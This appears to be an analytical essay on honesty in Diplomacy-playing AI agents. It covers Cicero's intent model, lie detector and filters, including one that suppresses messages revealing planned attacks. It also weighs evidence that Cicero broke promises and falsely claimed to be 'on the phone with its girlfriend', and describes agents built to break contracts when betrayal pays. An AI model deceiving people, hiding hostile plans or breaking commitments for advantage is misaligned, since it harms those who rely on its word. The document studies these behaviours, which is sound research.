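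Bakhtin and colleagues therefore defined the intent of a message as the moves that both players would most likely make if the conversation stopped there. They trained another model, the intent model, to predict those moves. Because it also learned from human games, they first used a lie detector to remove turns in which somebody seemed to have deceived another player.

The lie detector relies on the fact that people complain when someone breaks a promise. It uses a language model of Diplomacy conversation to estimate how likely an accusation would be at the start of the next turn. The score for turn *t* is

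L = max_{i,j} Σ_{m ∈ M} P_{i→j}(m | s_{t+1}, D_t),

where D_t is the turn's dialogue, s_{t+1} is the situation at the start of the next turn, and M is a list of messages such as "you lied to me last turn". P_{i→j}(m | …) is the probability that player *i* would send message *m* to player *j*. The researchers removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores and called the rest the "truthful" subset.

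This method needs no hand-labelled examples of lies, and it works even if the victim never complained. But it detects grounds for complaint, so a player who honestly changed his plans may get a high score, and a lie that the moves don't expose may get a low one. This matters little for labelling, because a promise that doesn't match the final orders gives a bad label whether or not the sender was lying. Meta chose the 5% cut-off, so it doesn't measure how often people lie in Diplomacy.

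Because players may change their minds later, the researchers showed the intent model each conversation only up to the message it was labelling. They then added an invented message from each player that read "I've entered those orders." This made the model predict moves as if both players had agreed. For example, the other player may well refuse the request "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?", but its label should still have the army moving to Burgundy.

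The researchers tested the labels on 194 messages that they had annotated by hand with the correct orders. Each row of the table adds one change to the version in the row above.

| Version of the intent model | Predictions that contained the correct orders |
|---|---|
| Basic model | 77% |
| Started from a model trained on Diplomacy messages | 87% |
| Agreement messages added | 93% |
| Trained on the truthful subset | 97% |

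The lie detector accounts for the last four points, or about eight messages. The test used messages that implied particular orders, so it doesn't show how well the model labelled vague assurances such as "you can trust me this year".

The dialogue model's training data still included the suspected lies. Brown and colleagues say they trained the intent model on the truthful subset, then used it to label every message. If a human player promised France that he would stay out of Burgundy and then moved in, the intent model would probably label his message with a plan to stay out, because that is what he promised. The dialogue model could then learn from this lie how people write when they mean to stay out of Burgundy.

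This is a clever way to learn honest writing from dishonest players, but people rarely tell their victims about an attack, so the training data contained few messages labelled with a hostile plan against the recipient. The model therefore had the fewest examples of honesty to learn from in situations where honesty would most hurt its chances in the game. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that hostile intents sometimes fell outside the dialogue model's training data.

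### What the intents changed

Two expert Diplomacy players, both members of the research team, rated unfiltered messages from three versions of the dialogue model. They had picked 126 interesting situations from human games, and didn't know which version had written which message.

| What the model received | Consistent with the position | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
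| Conversation only | 61.90% | 76.19% | 20.64% |
| Conversation and position | 84.13% | 83.33% | 29.37% |
| Conversation, position and intent | 87.30% | 92.86% | 37.30% |

Adding the intent reduced the number of messages that conflicted with the plan from 21 to nine. But messages from a model without access to the plan still agreed with it five times out of six, presumably because many messages don't commit the sender to anything. So the 92.86% agreement rate doesn't measure how often Cicero was accurate when it described its moves.

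It is less clear whether the intents helped Cicero win. In simulated games against six agents that imitated human players, Cicero scored 32.0% on average, while a version without intents or filters scored 35.5%. Against six copies of Cicero, that version scored 14.5%, almost exactly an equal one-seventh share.

Brown and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the first result. In human games, players who exchange many friendly messages tend to be allies, and the imitation agents had learned to be friendly to anyone who wrote to them a lot. The version without filters sent more messages, and the agents hardly reacted to what the messages said. Human players would notice contradictions, so these simulations are a poor test of whether honesty is an advantage.

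### How much a promise counts when Cicero chooses its moves

Messages also affected Cicero's plans. The planner started from a model that predicted what human players would do, given the board and the conversation. This prediction is the policy τ, and the planner assumed that each player *i* looks for a policy π_i that maximises

u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ · D(π_i, τ_i),

where u_i is the player's expected score and π_−i stands for the other players' policies. As in Diplodocus, D measures the distance from human-like play and λ sets how much that distance counts. In Cicero, however, τ changes with every message. If Austria and Italy have agreed on an attack, τ gives the agreed moves a high probability, and the planner expects Italy to make them unless Italy could do much better with something else.

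To predict other players' moves, the planner used six values of λ between 0.001 and 0.3, adjusted for how uncertain the position was. High values represented players who do what the conversation suggests, and low values those who pursue the best result. The planner made these predictions for one pair of players at a time, so that a secret deal with Italy didn't affect what it expected from France.

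For its own orders, Cicero used a simpler rule. It chose the set of orders *a* with the highest value of

u(a) + λ log τ(a), with λ = 0.003,

where u(a) is Cicero's expected final score if it plays *a* and the others play as predicted. An outright win scores 1, and the average score is 1/7, or about 0.143.

Suppose Cicero has promised Serbia's support to Italy and now sees a better use for that unit. If τ makes keeping the promise ten times as likely as breaking it, the second term favours keeping it by

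0.003 × ln 10 ≈ 0.007.

Cicero will therefore break the promise if that raises its expected score by more than about 0.007, a twentieth of the average score.

A single supply centre can be worth much more than that. In the earlier scoring example, three players finished with 17, 10 and 7 centres. If the player with 7 had taken one from the player with 10, its score would have risen from about 0.112 to 0.147. For the rule to outweigh this gain, keeping the promise would have to be roughly 140,000 times as likely as breaking it.

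Brown and colleagues say, accurately, that the term made Cicero prefer moves consistent with its dialogue when several moves had similar values. A promise is therefore little more than a tie-breaker. The term even favours betraying Italy if most people in Cicero's position would do so. In the question session, MetaAI_Official said the agent always tries to maximise its own score, apart from this penalty for departing from human-like play.

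A promise could influence Cicero's moves in two other ways. The planner evaluated only 35 sets of orders for each player, chosen for their probability under τ, so it might never consider a betrayal that looked very unlikely for a human. Keeping the promise could also be the better move. If Italy is about to attack as agreed, a joint attack may succeed where Cicero's alternative would fail.

In the league games, Cicero's conversations led to somewhat more cooperation. Brown and colleagues compared Cicero's final orders with the orders it would have given at the start of each turn, before anyone had sent a message. They counted supports between Cicero and another player in which the supported unit made the move. The final orders produced 2.6 of these per game and the earlier ones about 2.1, compared with 3.5 for the human players. These counts don't show how many promises Cicero kept.

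The expected score u also left out much of the damage that a broken promise does to trust. The model that estimated u received the board and recent orders, but no messages. It may have learned that players retaliate when attacked, but it couldn't distinguish an attack that broke a promise from one that didn't. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages might affect its relationships over the course of a game.

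A larger λ would have made Cicero's moves follow its conversations more closely, but it would also have made Cicero easier to fool. In one position, the human-imitation model gave a 94% probability that England would send an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this, and the model gave Belgium an 85% probability. In human games, players send such thanks after a real agreement, so the message made the model predict the move that Russia described. With a large λ, Cicero would have made such moves even when it had not agreed to them.

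### Promises that outlast the plan

Cicero recalculated its intent every time it sent or received a message, and played the latest one at the end of the turn. Each message was therefore tied to the plan at the time of writing, but the plan could change afterwards. MetaAI_Official confirms that Cicero didn't always follow through on what it had discussed, because it might later choose different moves.

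Cicero's messages were based on its current plans, but they did little to constrain its later moves. Like the French player who gave up the attack on Belgium, Cicero could withdraw promised support after getting new information, and nothing in the system required it to tell its ally. A separate model decided whether to write to each player, using the conversation and the board but not Cicero's intent. The developers added a rule that made Cicero try to send a message when its initial intent involved helping the other player or attacking a common enemy, but they describe no such rule for withdrawing an offer of help.

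The speed of the league games further weakened the link between Cicero's messages and its planned moves. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, so Meta ran each of Cicero's six conversations on its own machine and used another to update its orders. Each conversation's machine restarted its work only when the player in that conversation sent a message, so its information about the other conversations could be slightly out of date. Presumably two machines could sometimes generate messages based on different plans.

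Cicero's promises about later turns were tied even less closely to its planned moves. An intent included orders up to the next turn in which units move, but the planner chose only the current turn's orders. To save time, a model that imitated human intents filled in the rest. In Meta's example from the game year 1901, Italy says it will need Cicero's help in 1902, and Cicero replies, "Of course, happy to do that!" At most, this reply was based on a guess about what a human in Cicero's position would do next, and Cicero would plan its moves afresh in 1902.

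### Filters for nonsense and rudeness

Cicero's largest message filter combined 16 classifiers trained to tell real human messages from corrupted ones. The researchers made the corrupted messages by swapping place names, removing earlier messages so that a reply no longer made sense, and having weaker models fill in missing words. One classifier specialised in negations such as "can't" and "won't", where a mistake can turn a refusal into a promise. Cicero discarded a message if any one of the 16 scored it as likely enough to be corrupted.

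The researchers tuned this filter on 1,448 messages, including 348 that experts had judged to be nonsense. It caught 90.2% of the nonsense but rejected 63.19% of all the messages, so nearly two thirds of those it rejected were sensible. On a separate set of 362 messages it caught 83% of the nonsense, and in the league games it rejected about 53% of the model's messages.

Such waste was tolerable because the model could write another message. The greater risk was that filtering would leave only bland messages, such as "ok", which are rarely nonsense. Brown and colleagues found little sign of this. Among messages of at least 30 characters, filtering reduced the median length by only 1.7%.

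Cicero still sent some contradictory messages. In a game against one of the researchers, it asked Italy to move an army from Apulia to Venice, then wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice". Italy pointed out that the move had been Cicero's idea.

Other filters dealt with manners, since the human messages included plenty of abuse. Ordinary toxicity classifiers didn't work because "Let's attack France" is a normal suggestion in the game, so the researchers built a list of banned phrases. They started with an existing list of offensive words, searched the human messages for more, and had the dialogue model complete phrases such as "He's such a..." to collect insults. In a sample of 1,330 unfiltered messages, the filter caught only four. Politeness was easier to enforce than honesty, because a program can recognise most insults without knowing what Cicero plans to do.

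The researchers also blocked about 100 words and phrases such as "timezone" and "previous game". Human players often chat about such things, and the model had learned to invent similar details about itself.

### Checking a message against the plan

The dialogue model sometimes contradicted the intent it had received, so Meta added a filter for this too. It takes Cicero's planned orders *a* and uses a model of human play to estimate how likely they look before and after a candidate message *m*. It rejects the message if

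P(a | conversation and m) − P(a | conversation) < −0.005.

Suppose Cicero plans to attack Bulgaria, but the candidate message promises to support Italy there. The message would make a reader consider Cicero's own attack less likely. If the estimated probability of that attack falls from 10% to 2%, the difference is −0.08 and the filter rejects the message. A message asking about Russia would hardly change the estimate, so it would pass.

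To set the threshold, Bakhtin and colleagues used 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of Cicero had played against people. Annotators had found 20 that contradicted the intent. The filter caught 13 of these (65%) but rejected 24% of all the messages, so it discarded about 18 harmless messages for every contradiction it caught.

Twenty cases are too few for a precise estimate. A standard 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 41% to 85%, and the true rate may be towards the lower end because the researchers picked the threshold using the same messages. A Diplomacy expert reviewed five self-play games and found that most rejected messages were not clear contradictions, but that the filter still improved the dialogue by removing poor or empty messages. In the league games, the filter rejected 18.78% of generated messages.

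The fixed threshold may also let some contradictory messages through. If the model gives Cicero's planned orders a probability of only 0.4%, no message can lower it by 0.5 percentage points, so even a flat contradiction would pass. Surprise attacks are the plans most likely to have such low probabilities. This reasoning assumes that the filter uses the plain difference between the two probabilities, as Brown and colleagues' description suggests. The filter also checks only Cicero's own orders for the current turn, so it would miss a false promise about next year.

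### Keeping hostile plans quiet

Because its messages were based on real plans, Cicero could also warn a player it was about to attack, which Brown and colleagues compare to announcing in rock-paper-scissors that you will play rock. They added a filter that estimates how each candidate message would affect Cicero's expected score.

For each of eight candidate messages, the planner predicts how the recipient would play after reading it, then calculates the value of Cicero's planned orders against that play. If Cicero is about to attack Turkey, a message that mentions the attack gets a low value because it will make Turkey more likely to defend. The filter applies when the values of the best and worst messages differ by at least 0.007, or by a factor of at least 1.1, which the researchers expected in about 15% of cases. It removes the three worst messages, and Cicero picks one of the others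 at random.

The threshold of 0.007 is almost exactly the bonus that the rule for choosing moves gives to keeping a promise that is ten times as likely to be kept as broken. Cicero would thus start to censor its messages at about the same loss of expected score that would lead it to break such a promise.

In a test with 127 scenarios, experts preferred the message the filter accepted to the one it rejected 62% of the time when they had a preference. The researchers kept the filter mild to prevent the worst blunders without restricting the dialogue too much. If four of the eight candidate messages revealed an attack, for example, one would survive and have a one in five chance of being selected.

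When Cicero planned an attack, its two main checks on message content had opposing effects. The intent check was supposed to remove messages that made the attack seem less likely, while the value filter helped Cicero withhold its hostile plans by removing messages that would help the victim prepare. A message about something else could pass both. A false reassurance would score well under the value filter, since it might lead the victim to leave a centre undefended. Cicero therefore depended on its intent training and the imperfect intent check to prevent such lies.

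### A rough count of contradictions

Cicero sent 5,277 messages in 40 league games, about 132 per game. If 7% of them had contradicted its plans, as in the expert ratings, each game would have had about nine such messages. A filter that caught 65% of these would have let about three through per game.

This estimate is rough because it combines results from different tests. The 7% comes from 126 situations that experts chose as interesting, while the 65% comes from ordinary games with an early version of Cicero. In those games, only 2% of messages contradicted the intent, so about one such message per game would remain after filtering.

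The calculation also treats the 132 messages as unfiltered, although they had already passed Cicero's filter, which removed many consistent messages along with the contradictory ones. Correcting for this raises the higher estimate from about three per game to between four and five, and leaves the lower one at about one. Neither estimate includes promises that matched Cicero's plan when it made them but that it later broke, because none of the filters compared its final orders with its earlier messages.

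## Whether Cicero was honest in play

In the Cicero paper, Bakhtin and colleagues claim that controlling the agent's dialogue through its planner made it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", though they acknowledge that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. Members of the team made stronger claims in public. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*, researcher Mike Lewis tweeted that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab", but that "sometimes it changes its mind". In the question session, MetaAI_Official said that Cicero "does not intentionally lie" to mislead its opponents.

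Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert who worked on the project, told Vice that Cicero played better when it didn't lie, and that it would usually answer a specific question honestly. Vice quoted him in full but dropped the "usually" in its own text, writing that Cicero does not lie.

These claims need different evidence. "Largely honest" is a claim about frequency, so a few lies don't refute it. "Never intentionally" is a claim about where false messages come from, so the messages alone can't settle it. Goff's claim is about cause and effect, and Meta's simulated games, in which Cicero scored slightly higher without intents or filters, don't support it. However, those games were a weak test.

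### What the score leaves out

Cicero averaged a score of 25.8% across its 40 league games, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked second among the 19 participants who played at least five games, and it won an eight-game tournament within the league. These results don't measure honesty, because the score depends only on supply centres.

Cicero's messages may not have contributed much to its success. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 180 games in which all seven players were copies of Cicero, but only three could send messages. In a third of the games these three wrote freely, in another third they could send only messages about game actions, and in the rest they sent random messages from old games.

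The most successful kind of communication gained Cicero only 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing as France instead of Russia gained it 2.8. The result may not carry over to the league, because people react to messages more than copies of Cicero do. But it shows that Cicero can play about as well when its messages are random.

### The promise to England

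In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined transcripts of Cicero's games and concluded that it was "an expert liar". They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than telling the truth. The definition doesn't require an AI system to have beliefs or goals of its own.

Park and colleagues take their main example from a game that Cicero won as France. Cicero agreed with Germany on a move into the North Sea, then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception, meaning that Cicero made a promise it never intended to keep. They publish selected messages but not the orders, so the example doesn't show what Cicero's units did that turn.

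There are at least three ways this could have happened. Cicero may already have planned to help Germany when it wrote to England, in which case the message was a lie and the intent check, which missed about a third of contradictions in Meta's test, failed to stop it. Cicero may instead have switched its plan to supporting England and then switched back. Or the promise may have fallen outside the plan. An intent is a list of unconditional orders, so a promise to help in case of an invasion neither clearly matches nor clearly contradicts it.

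Park and colleagues reject the second explanation because Cicero had plotted with Germany before it reassured England. This argument is weaker for Cicero because it recalculated its intent after every message it sent or received, with little to keep the new intent consistent with the previous one. The argument would be strong if applied to a person, who is unlikely to drop a plot and resume it between messages.

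Cicero's design could even have shifted its plans in favour of whichever player it was writing to. Brown and colleagues describe how, before planning a message, Cicero added to its options a set of orders suited to that conversation. If two plans had nearly equal value, it might therefore have favoured England while writing to England and Germany while writing to Germany. England would then have been badly misled even though each message was sincere.

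Only the intent behind the message to England could settle the matter, and Park and colleagues don't report that intent. Still, "premeditated" suggests more planning than Cicero could do. Its planner chose orders, and no part of the system planned a series of messages to win England's trust. But its value filter removed messages that would help a victim prepare, so Cicero could send a useful falsehood without having planned it.

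Park and colleagues give another example from the same game. Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of units, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. Here the promise came before the proposal, so a change of plan is a more natural explanation.

### The broken agreement with Russia

In another game, Cicero played Austria and made a non-aggression agreement with the human player controlling Russia. It later broke the agreement by attacking Russia. That doesn't show that Cicero was lying when it agreed, because its plan at the time may have been peaceful, and the exchange that Park and colleagues quote took place after the attack.

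When Russia asked why Austria had attacked, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to "take the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then turn on Austria. This could be an honest account of a changed forecast, since Cicero's planner did predict other players' moves. However, Cicero's intents contained only orders, so they gave little control over its explanations. The language model had learned from human games how players justify an attack, and it could have produced this sentence whether or not the planner had predicted a Russian betrayal.

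Cicero broke its promise by attacking, but its explanation may still have been true. That depends on what the planner had predicted, which the conversation doesn't show.

### "On the phone"

In the third case, Cicero's computers failed for ten minutes during a game, and a human player later asked where it had been. Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. This case is simpler because the false statement wasn't about a plan, so a change of plan can't excuse it.

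The most likely cause was the language model's tendency to invent personal details, which it had learned from human players' chat. Meta's list of blocked phrases couldn't cover every excuse a person might give.

Park and colleagues suggest that the answer may have helped Cicero by making the other player trust it as a human. That is possible, but they give no evidence that the answer affected the game or that Cicero produced it for that purpose. The player who asked got a false answer either way, but it is better described as an error of the language model than as a strategic lie.

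### Testing the "changed its mind" defence

Cicero's team defended its honesty in 2022, before Park and colleagues published their criticism. They said that Cicero based each message on its plan at the time, and that if it later acted differently, its plan had changed.

Bakhtin and colleagues give an example where this description is reasonable. Cicero, playing France, proposes to England that they stop fighting. If England agrees to withdraw its fleet, Cicero withdraws its own. If England refuses, saying it can't trust Cicero, Cicero attacks. If England agrees only on condition that Cicero's armies leave two exposed positions, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps the armies on the coast. In each case Cicero's plan responds to what England said, and few players would call that dishonest.

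The defence is weaker when nothing new has happened. Cicero recalculated its plan even after sending its own messages, so it could abandon a promise without learning anything new. A person who did this repeatedly would soon lose the excuse of having changed their mind, even if they had meant every promise. When Cicero changed its plan, nothing required it to warn the player who was relying on the old one.

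The word "intentionally" also makes the team's claim very hard to refute. A false message can be explained as a language-model error, which nobody intended, or as the result of a changed plan, in which case it was sincere when Cicero sent it. Almost any false message fits one of these explanations, so the claim is little help in judging how far an ally could rely on Cicero.

### Twenty-four games against people

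Wongkamjan and colleagues also measured how often Cicero broke its word to people. They ran 24 games with two to four human players each, and Cicero controlled the remaining powers. The games took more than 200 hours of human playing time and produced 27,665 messages. Unlike Meta, the researchers told players beforehand that they would face an AI.

Players entered their planned moves before each round of negotiation, and the researchers logged Cicero's plans. Human players also marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each one they received as true or a lie. A program then translated the messages into a structured notation and extracted the moves that the sender had committed to. It counted a commitment as broken if

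a_msg ∉ A_final,

that is, if the promised action a_msg was not among the sender's final orders A_final. It counted persuasion as successful if a player made a move that another had suggested and that was missing from the player's initial plan.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Successful persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |
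| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | 7.0% |

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, yet per message it broke commitments to people about half as often as people did to one another. It was also about half as successful at persuading people as they were at persuading one another. These results fit poorly with the description of Cicero as an expert liar.

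The detector made many mistakes, however. Among 4,792 messages that experts checked, it flagged 20 correctly and 19 wrongly, and missed another eight. If it was equally unreliable for both kinds of player, correcting for these errors would widen the gap, to roughly 0.5% for Cicero and 1.6% for humans when writing to humans. The detector also missed false promises of alliance, which name no particular move and which the human players often made.

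The choice of denominator matters more, because Cicero sent about 205 messages per game, nearly twice as many as a human player. Counted per player instead of per message, each copy of Cicero broke about 1.3 commitments per game and each human about 1.4. The most useful figure would be the share of promises that each kind of player kept, but the study reports broken commitments as a share of all messages, including those that contained no promise.

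The comparison with final orders also tests whether players keep promises, whereas Meta aimed for sincerity. Human players changed their minds too. One playing France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as truthful, and then moved in. In one sample, experts judged 16 human messages deceptive, but the senders had not marked 13 of them as lies. Meta's defence of Cicero therefore applies to people as well, and a fair comparison has to excuse changes of mind in both or in neither.

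### How honest Cicero seemed

Players' impressions differed from the detector's results. They marked 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. In the survey, 45% agreed that human players had communicated transparently, but only 17% said the same of the AI players.

These suspicions are poor evidence of lying. Recipients marked 162 messages between humans as lies, but the senders had marked only five of those as lies. Players had also become fairly good at recognising Cicero, and they may have distrusted it because it was a machine or because its messages made little sense.

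Jonathan May, one of the researchers, told Lee (2024), in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, that Cicero's messages were "garbage" if you followed them over a game, and that they didn't reflect what the agent was doing. The low rate of broken commitments doesn't contradict him, because a player can write a lot of nonsense without promising a specific move. But the nonsense may explain why Cicero seemed dishonest, since other players often can't tell whether an ally is confused or deceitful.

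People also lied to Cicero more often than to each other. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero (5.3%) as lies, compared with 45 of their messages to other humans (2.0%). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players thought Cicero wouldn't hold a grudge.

### How often people lie in Diplomacy

A larger set of human games, twelve played without Cicero, gives some idea of how much lying is normal. Peskov and colleagues had the players mark their own lies as they wrote. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the players marked 842 of 17,289 messages (4.9%) as lies. It classifies 286 of these, or 1.7% of all messages, as lies about moves. Smaller groups include 28 messages that feigned trust or loyalty and 27 false excuses, which is where Cicero's story about the phone call would belong.

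The nearest figure for Cicero is the earlier estimate that one to five messages per game contradicted its plans. That is roughly 1% to 3.5% of the messages it sent, a range that includes the human rate of lying about moves. However, experts judged Cicero's messages, whereas the people reported their own lies, and some may have been reluctant to admit them. The figures suggest that Cicero was not unusually dishonest about its moves, but they can't show that it was more honest than people.

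The 2025 paper also tests a way to warn players about deceptive proposals. It uses the part of Cicero that estimates a player's future score. Suppose player *j* asks player *i* to play â_i and promises to play â_j in return. Without the proposal, *i* would have played a_i, and *j* might secretly play a_j. The method calculates three values:

- **Bait:** u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(a_i, â_j), what the listener gains by accepting if the promise is kept.
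- **Switch:** u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(â_i, a_j), what the listener loses if the promise is broken after accepting.
- **Edge:** u_j(â_i, a_j) − u_j(a_i, a_j), what the proposer gains from the listener's acceptance while playing the secret move.

In one of the paper's examples, France believes a false promise that Italy will move an army from Tyrolia to Munich. As a result, France loses Burgundy and later Marseilles to Germany. The switch value compares France's prospects if Italy keeps that promise with its prospects if Italy doesn't.

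A small neural network combines these values with the text of the message. On 1,000 messages that included 80 lies, 95% of the messages it flagged were lies. For two methods based on a general language model, the figures were 15% and 10%, barely better than the 8% expected from flagging messages at random. These figures measure precision, and a detector can have high precision while missing most lies.

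The three values also measure temptation more than dishonesty. An honest ally who could gain a lot from betrayal produces the same numbers as a dishonest one, so the network has to use the text to tell them apart. A warning based on these values could still have helped England by prompting the player to ask what France stood to gain.

### What examples and rates can each establish

Park and colleagues looked for examples of deception, which they could have found even if Cicero was largely honest. If 1% of the 5,277 messages Cicero sent in the league were deceptive, there would be about 53 to choose from. A few selected examples can refute the claim that Cicero does not lie, but they can't show that it lied often, or more often than its opponents. To support their conclusion that Cicero shows "a clear pattern" of breaking commitments, Park and colleagues would also need to count the commitments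 it kept.

Meta's claim that Cicero was "largely honest" also requires such a count, which the paper doesn't provide. Its closest evidence is a rating that compared 126 unfiltered messages with Cicero's plans, not with its later moves.

A low rate of broken promises can also hide serious harm. Wongkamjan and colleagues count every broken commitment equally, though one about a minor support may not harm an ally at all and a false assurance at the right moment can decide a game. Park and colleagues point out that Cicero finished the game against England with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up, but they don't show how much of that lead came from the deception. A better study would weight each broken promise by how much it harmed the player who relied on it.

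### Playing without telling anyone

The 82 people in Meta's league games were also misled about whether they were playing against an AI agent, which no message filter covered. The website told users that it took part in AI research and that some game modes included AI agents, but Meta didn't tell the players that there was one in their games. None of their in-game messages indicated that they had noticed, although one player mentioned a suspicion about one of Cicero's accounts in a chat afterwards.

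Brown and colleagues say they withheld Cicero's identity because they wanted to see whether it could pass as a human and expected disclosure to make the comparison with human players unfair. In their earlier experiments without messages, several players said they had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it. After the league experiment, Meta told all the participants about Cicero, asked for consent to publish their conversations and offered them a way to contact the researchers.

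The second reason has good support. Players in the 24-game study knew that an AI was present, and they lied to Cicero more than twice as often as to one another. Disclosure would probably have changed Cicero's score in the league. But the same evidence shows why the league players might have wanted to know about the AI, since many of them would have negotiated differently.

This was the researchers' decision, so it shouldn't count as a lie by Cicero. But it did affect what an honest Cicero could say. When a player asked about its absence, the true answer was that its computers had failed, which would have revealed that it was a bot. In the same supplement, Brown and colleagues mention requiring bots to be disclosed in commercial and political settings as one protection against manipulation.

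Meta could have told the league that an AI would play in some games without saying which ones. Players would have been more suspicious of everybody, and it would have been harder for Cicero to pass as human. The 24-game study used a stronger warning and asked players to guess which powers were Cicero. Their guesses were graded by F-score, which combines missed bots and false accusations and equals 1 when every guess is right. The average was 0.58 by the end of the first turn with moves and 0.81 by the end of the game.

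## Agreements and penalties for breaking them among Diplomacy agents

Meta built checks on honesty into Cicero itself. Another approach lets an agent break its word and relies on the other players to make sure it doesn't gain by it. Human players already do this to some extent. A professional Diplomacy player explains in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that players have to lie sparingly, because each lie makes the other player less likely to trust them in future.

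In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) tested whether the same pressure works among artificial agents. Their agents make formal agreements about their next moves rather than exchanging free text, and some break those agreements.

### Agreements that a program can check

A contract between players *i* and *j* is a pair (R_i, R_j), where R_i is the set of orders the contract allows player *i* to give in the coming turn and R_j is the same for player *j*. A player who gives an order outside their set breaches the contract. The researchers tried two ways of reaching a contract.

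In the first, the only contract players can make is peace. Neither player may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help another unit do so. The contract takes effect if both players propose it, and an agent can be at peace with several others at once.

In the second, a contract specifies the exact orders both players will give. Each agent may send one proposal to each of the others, then choose one contract from those it has sent or received. A contract generally takes effect only if both sides choose it, so if an agent asks for too much, its partner is likely to choose a contract with another agent.

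Honesty here means keeping promises. Diplomacy players reveal their orders, so a program can find every breach by checking whether a player's orders are among those the agreement permits. This is much easier than extracting promises from English, which Wongkamjan and colleagues' detector had to do.

But the peace contract lasts one turn, which leaves a loophole. An agent can move an army next to its partner's undefended centre while they are at peace, then decline to renew. The partner does learn of the refusal before writing its own orders, a guarantee that Cicero's allies did not have.

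### Choosing what to propose

Kramár and colleagues started with agents that had learned to play Diplomacy without messages, first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. One neural network gives the agents' policy, and another estimates each player's chance of winning from a given position. The researchers added negotiation without changing either network.

To decide whether to propose peace, an agent simulates the next turn many times with the contract and many times without it. It proposes peace if its estimated chance of winning is higher with the contract.

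Exact orders are harder because there are at least 10²¹ legal combinations per turn. The agent samples some promising orders for itself and its partner, and scores each pair by

(d_i − d_i⁰) · (d_j − d_j⁰),

where d_i is player *i*'s chance of winning with the contract and d_i⁰ is the chance without it. This is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard way to choose a deal that benefits both sides. For example, suppose each player has a 15% chance without a deal. A contract that raises the chances to 19% and 16% scores 4 × 1 = 4, while one that raises both to 18% scores 3 × 3 = 9. The agent proposes the second even if the first would suit it better, because its partner is more likely to accept.

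The partner may also have a better offer from another player, so the agent simulates how all seven players might pair off and raises d_j⁰ if player *j* could do well with someone else.

Over 10,000 games, agents that could make contracts about exact orders won up to 2.49 times as often as agents with the same networks that could not negotiate. Agents that made peace contracts won up to 56% more often than those without negotiation. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators, since each had more possible partners.

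### Breaking agreements when it pays

In those games, the agents had to keep their contracts. The rules of Diplomacy don't require this, so the researchers added two kinds of agent that could break contracts.

The Simple Deviator makes contracts as usual, then chooses its orders as if it had made none. The Conditional Deviator compares the best orders that respect its contracts with the best orders it could give without that restriction, assuming in both cases that its partners will keep their side. It breaks a contract if doing so gives it even a slightly higher estimated chance of winning.

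Both Deviators did better than the agents that always kept their word, which were easy to exploit because they also ignored broken promises. The Conditional Deviator won two to three times as often as those agents. The Simple Deviator's success is more surprising, since it doesn't plan its betrayals. Presumably it gains because its partners have limited their own moves while it has not.

### Refusing further deals or fighting back

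Kramár and colleagues tested two kinds of defensive agent. Both negotiate normally until a partner breaks a contract with them, then treat that partner differently for the rest of the game.

The Binary Negotiator refuses all further contracts with the breaker. The Sanctioning Agent tries to make the breaker lose. Before the breach it chooses the orders that maximise V_i, its own chance of winning. Afterwards it maximises

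V_i − α · V_j,

where V_j is the breaker's chance of winning and α sets how much the agent cares about reducing it. The researchers used α = 1, so the agent would give up one percentage point of its own chance to take more than one from the breaker.

| Pairing | Result |
|---|---|
| Negotiators against silent agents | Negotiators win up to 56% more often with peace contracts, and up to 2.49 times as often with exact orders |
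| Simple Deviators against agents that keep every contract | Deviators win significantly more often |
| Conditional Deviators against agents that keep every contract | Deviators win two to three times as often |
| Conditional Deviators against Binary Negotiators | Deviators' advantage is much smaller, but may remain when there are few Binary Negotiators |
| Conditional Deviators against Sanctioning Agents | Deviators win much less often when Sanctioning Agents outnumber them |
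| One Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents | Deviator wins 1.7% more often with peace contracts, and 1.0% more often with exact orders |

The number of Sanctioning Agents in a game matters because only the wronged partner responds to a broken agreement. A Conditional Deviator surrounded by Sanctioning Agents soon has several enemies, but if it meets only one, it can keep exploiting everyone else.

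### An agent that chooses its moment

The Conditional Deviator is a weak test of these defences because it will start a feud early in the game for a tiny gain. The Learned Deviator keeps its contracts until two conditions hold on the same turn, then behaves like a Conditional Deviator.

The first condition is that the immediate gain from a breach exceeds a threshold. The second is that the other players' ability to retaliate is below another threshold. The researchers measure that ability as the smaller of two numbers: the winning chance of the agent's strongest contract partner, and the combined winning chance of all players other than the agent and that partner. If the first is low, no partner can do much harm. If the second is low, the partner is the only serious rival left and would be trying to stop the agent anyway.

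This agent is "learned" only in the sense that the researchers tuned its two thresholds, without changing the networks. They tried a grid of values, with more than 40,000 games for each setting, and picked the setting that won most often against six Sanctioning Agents.

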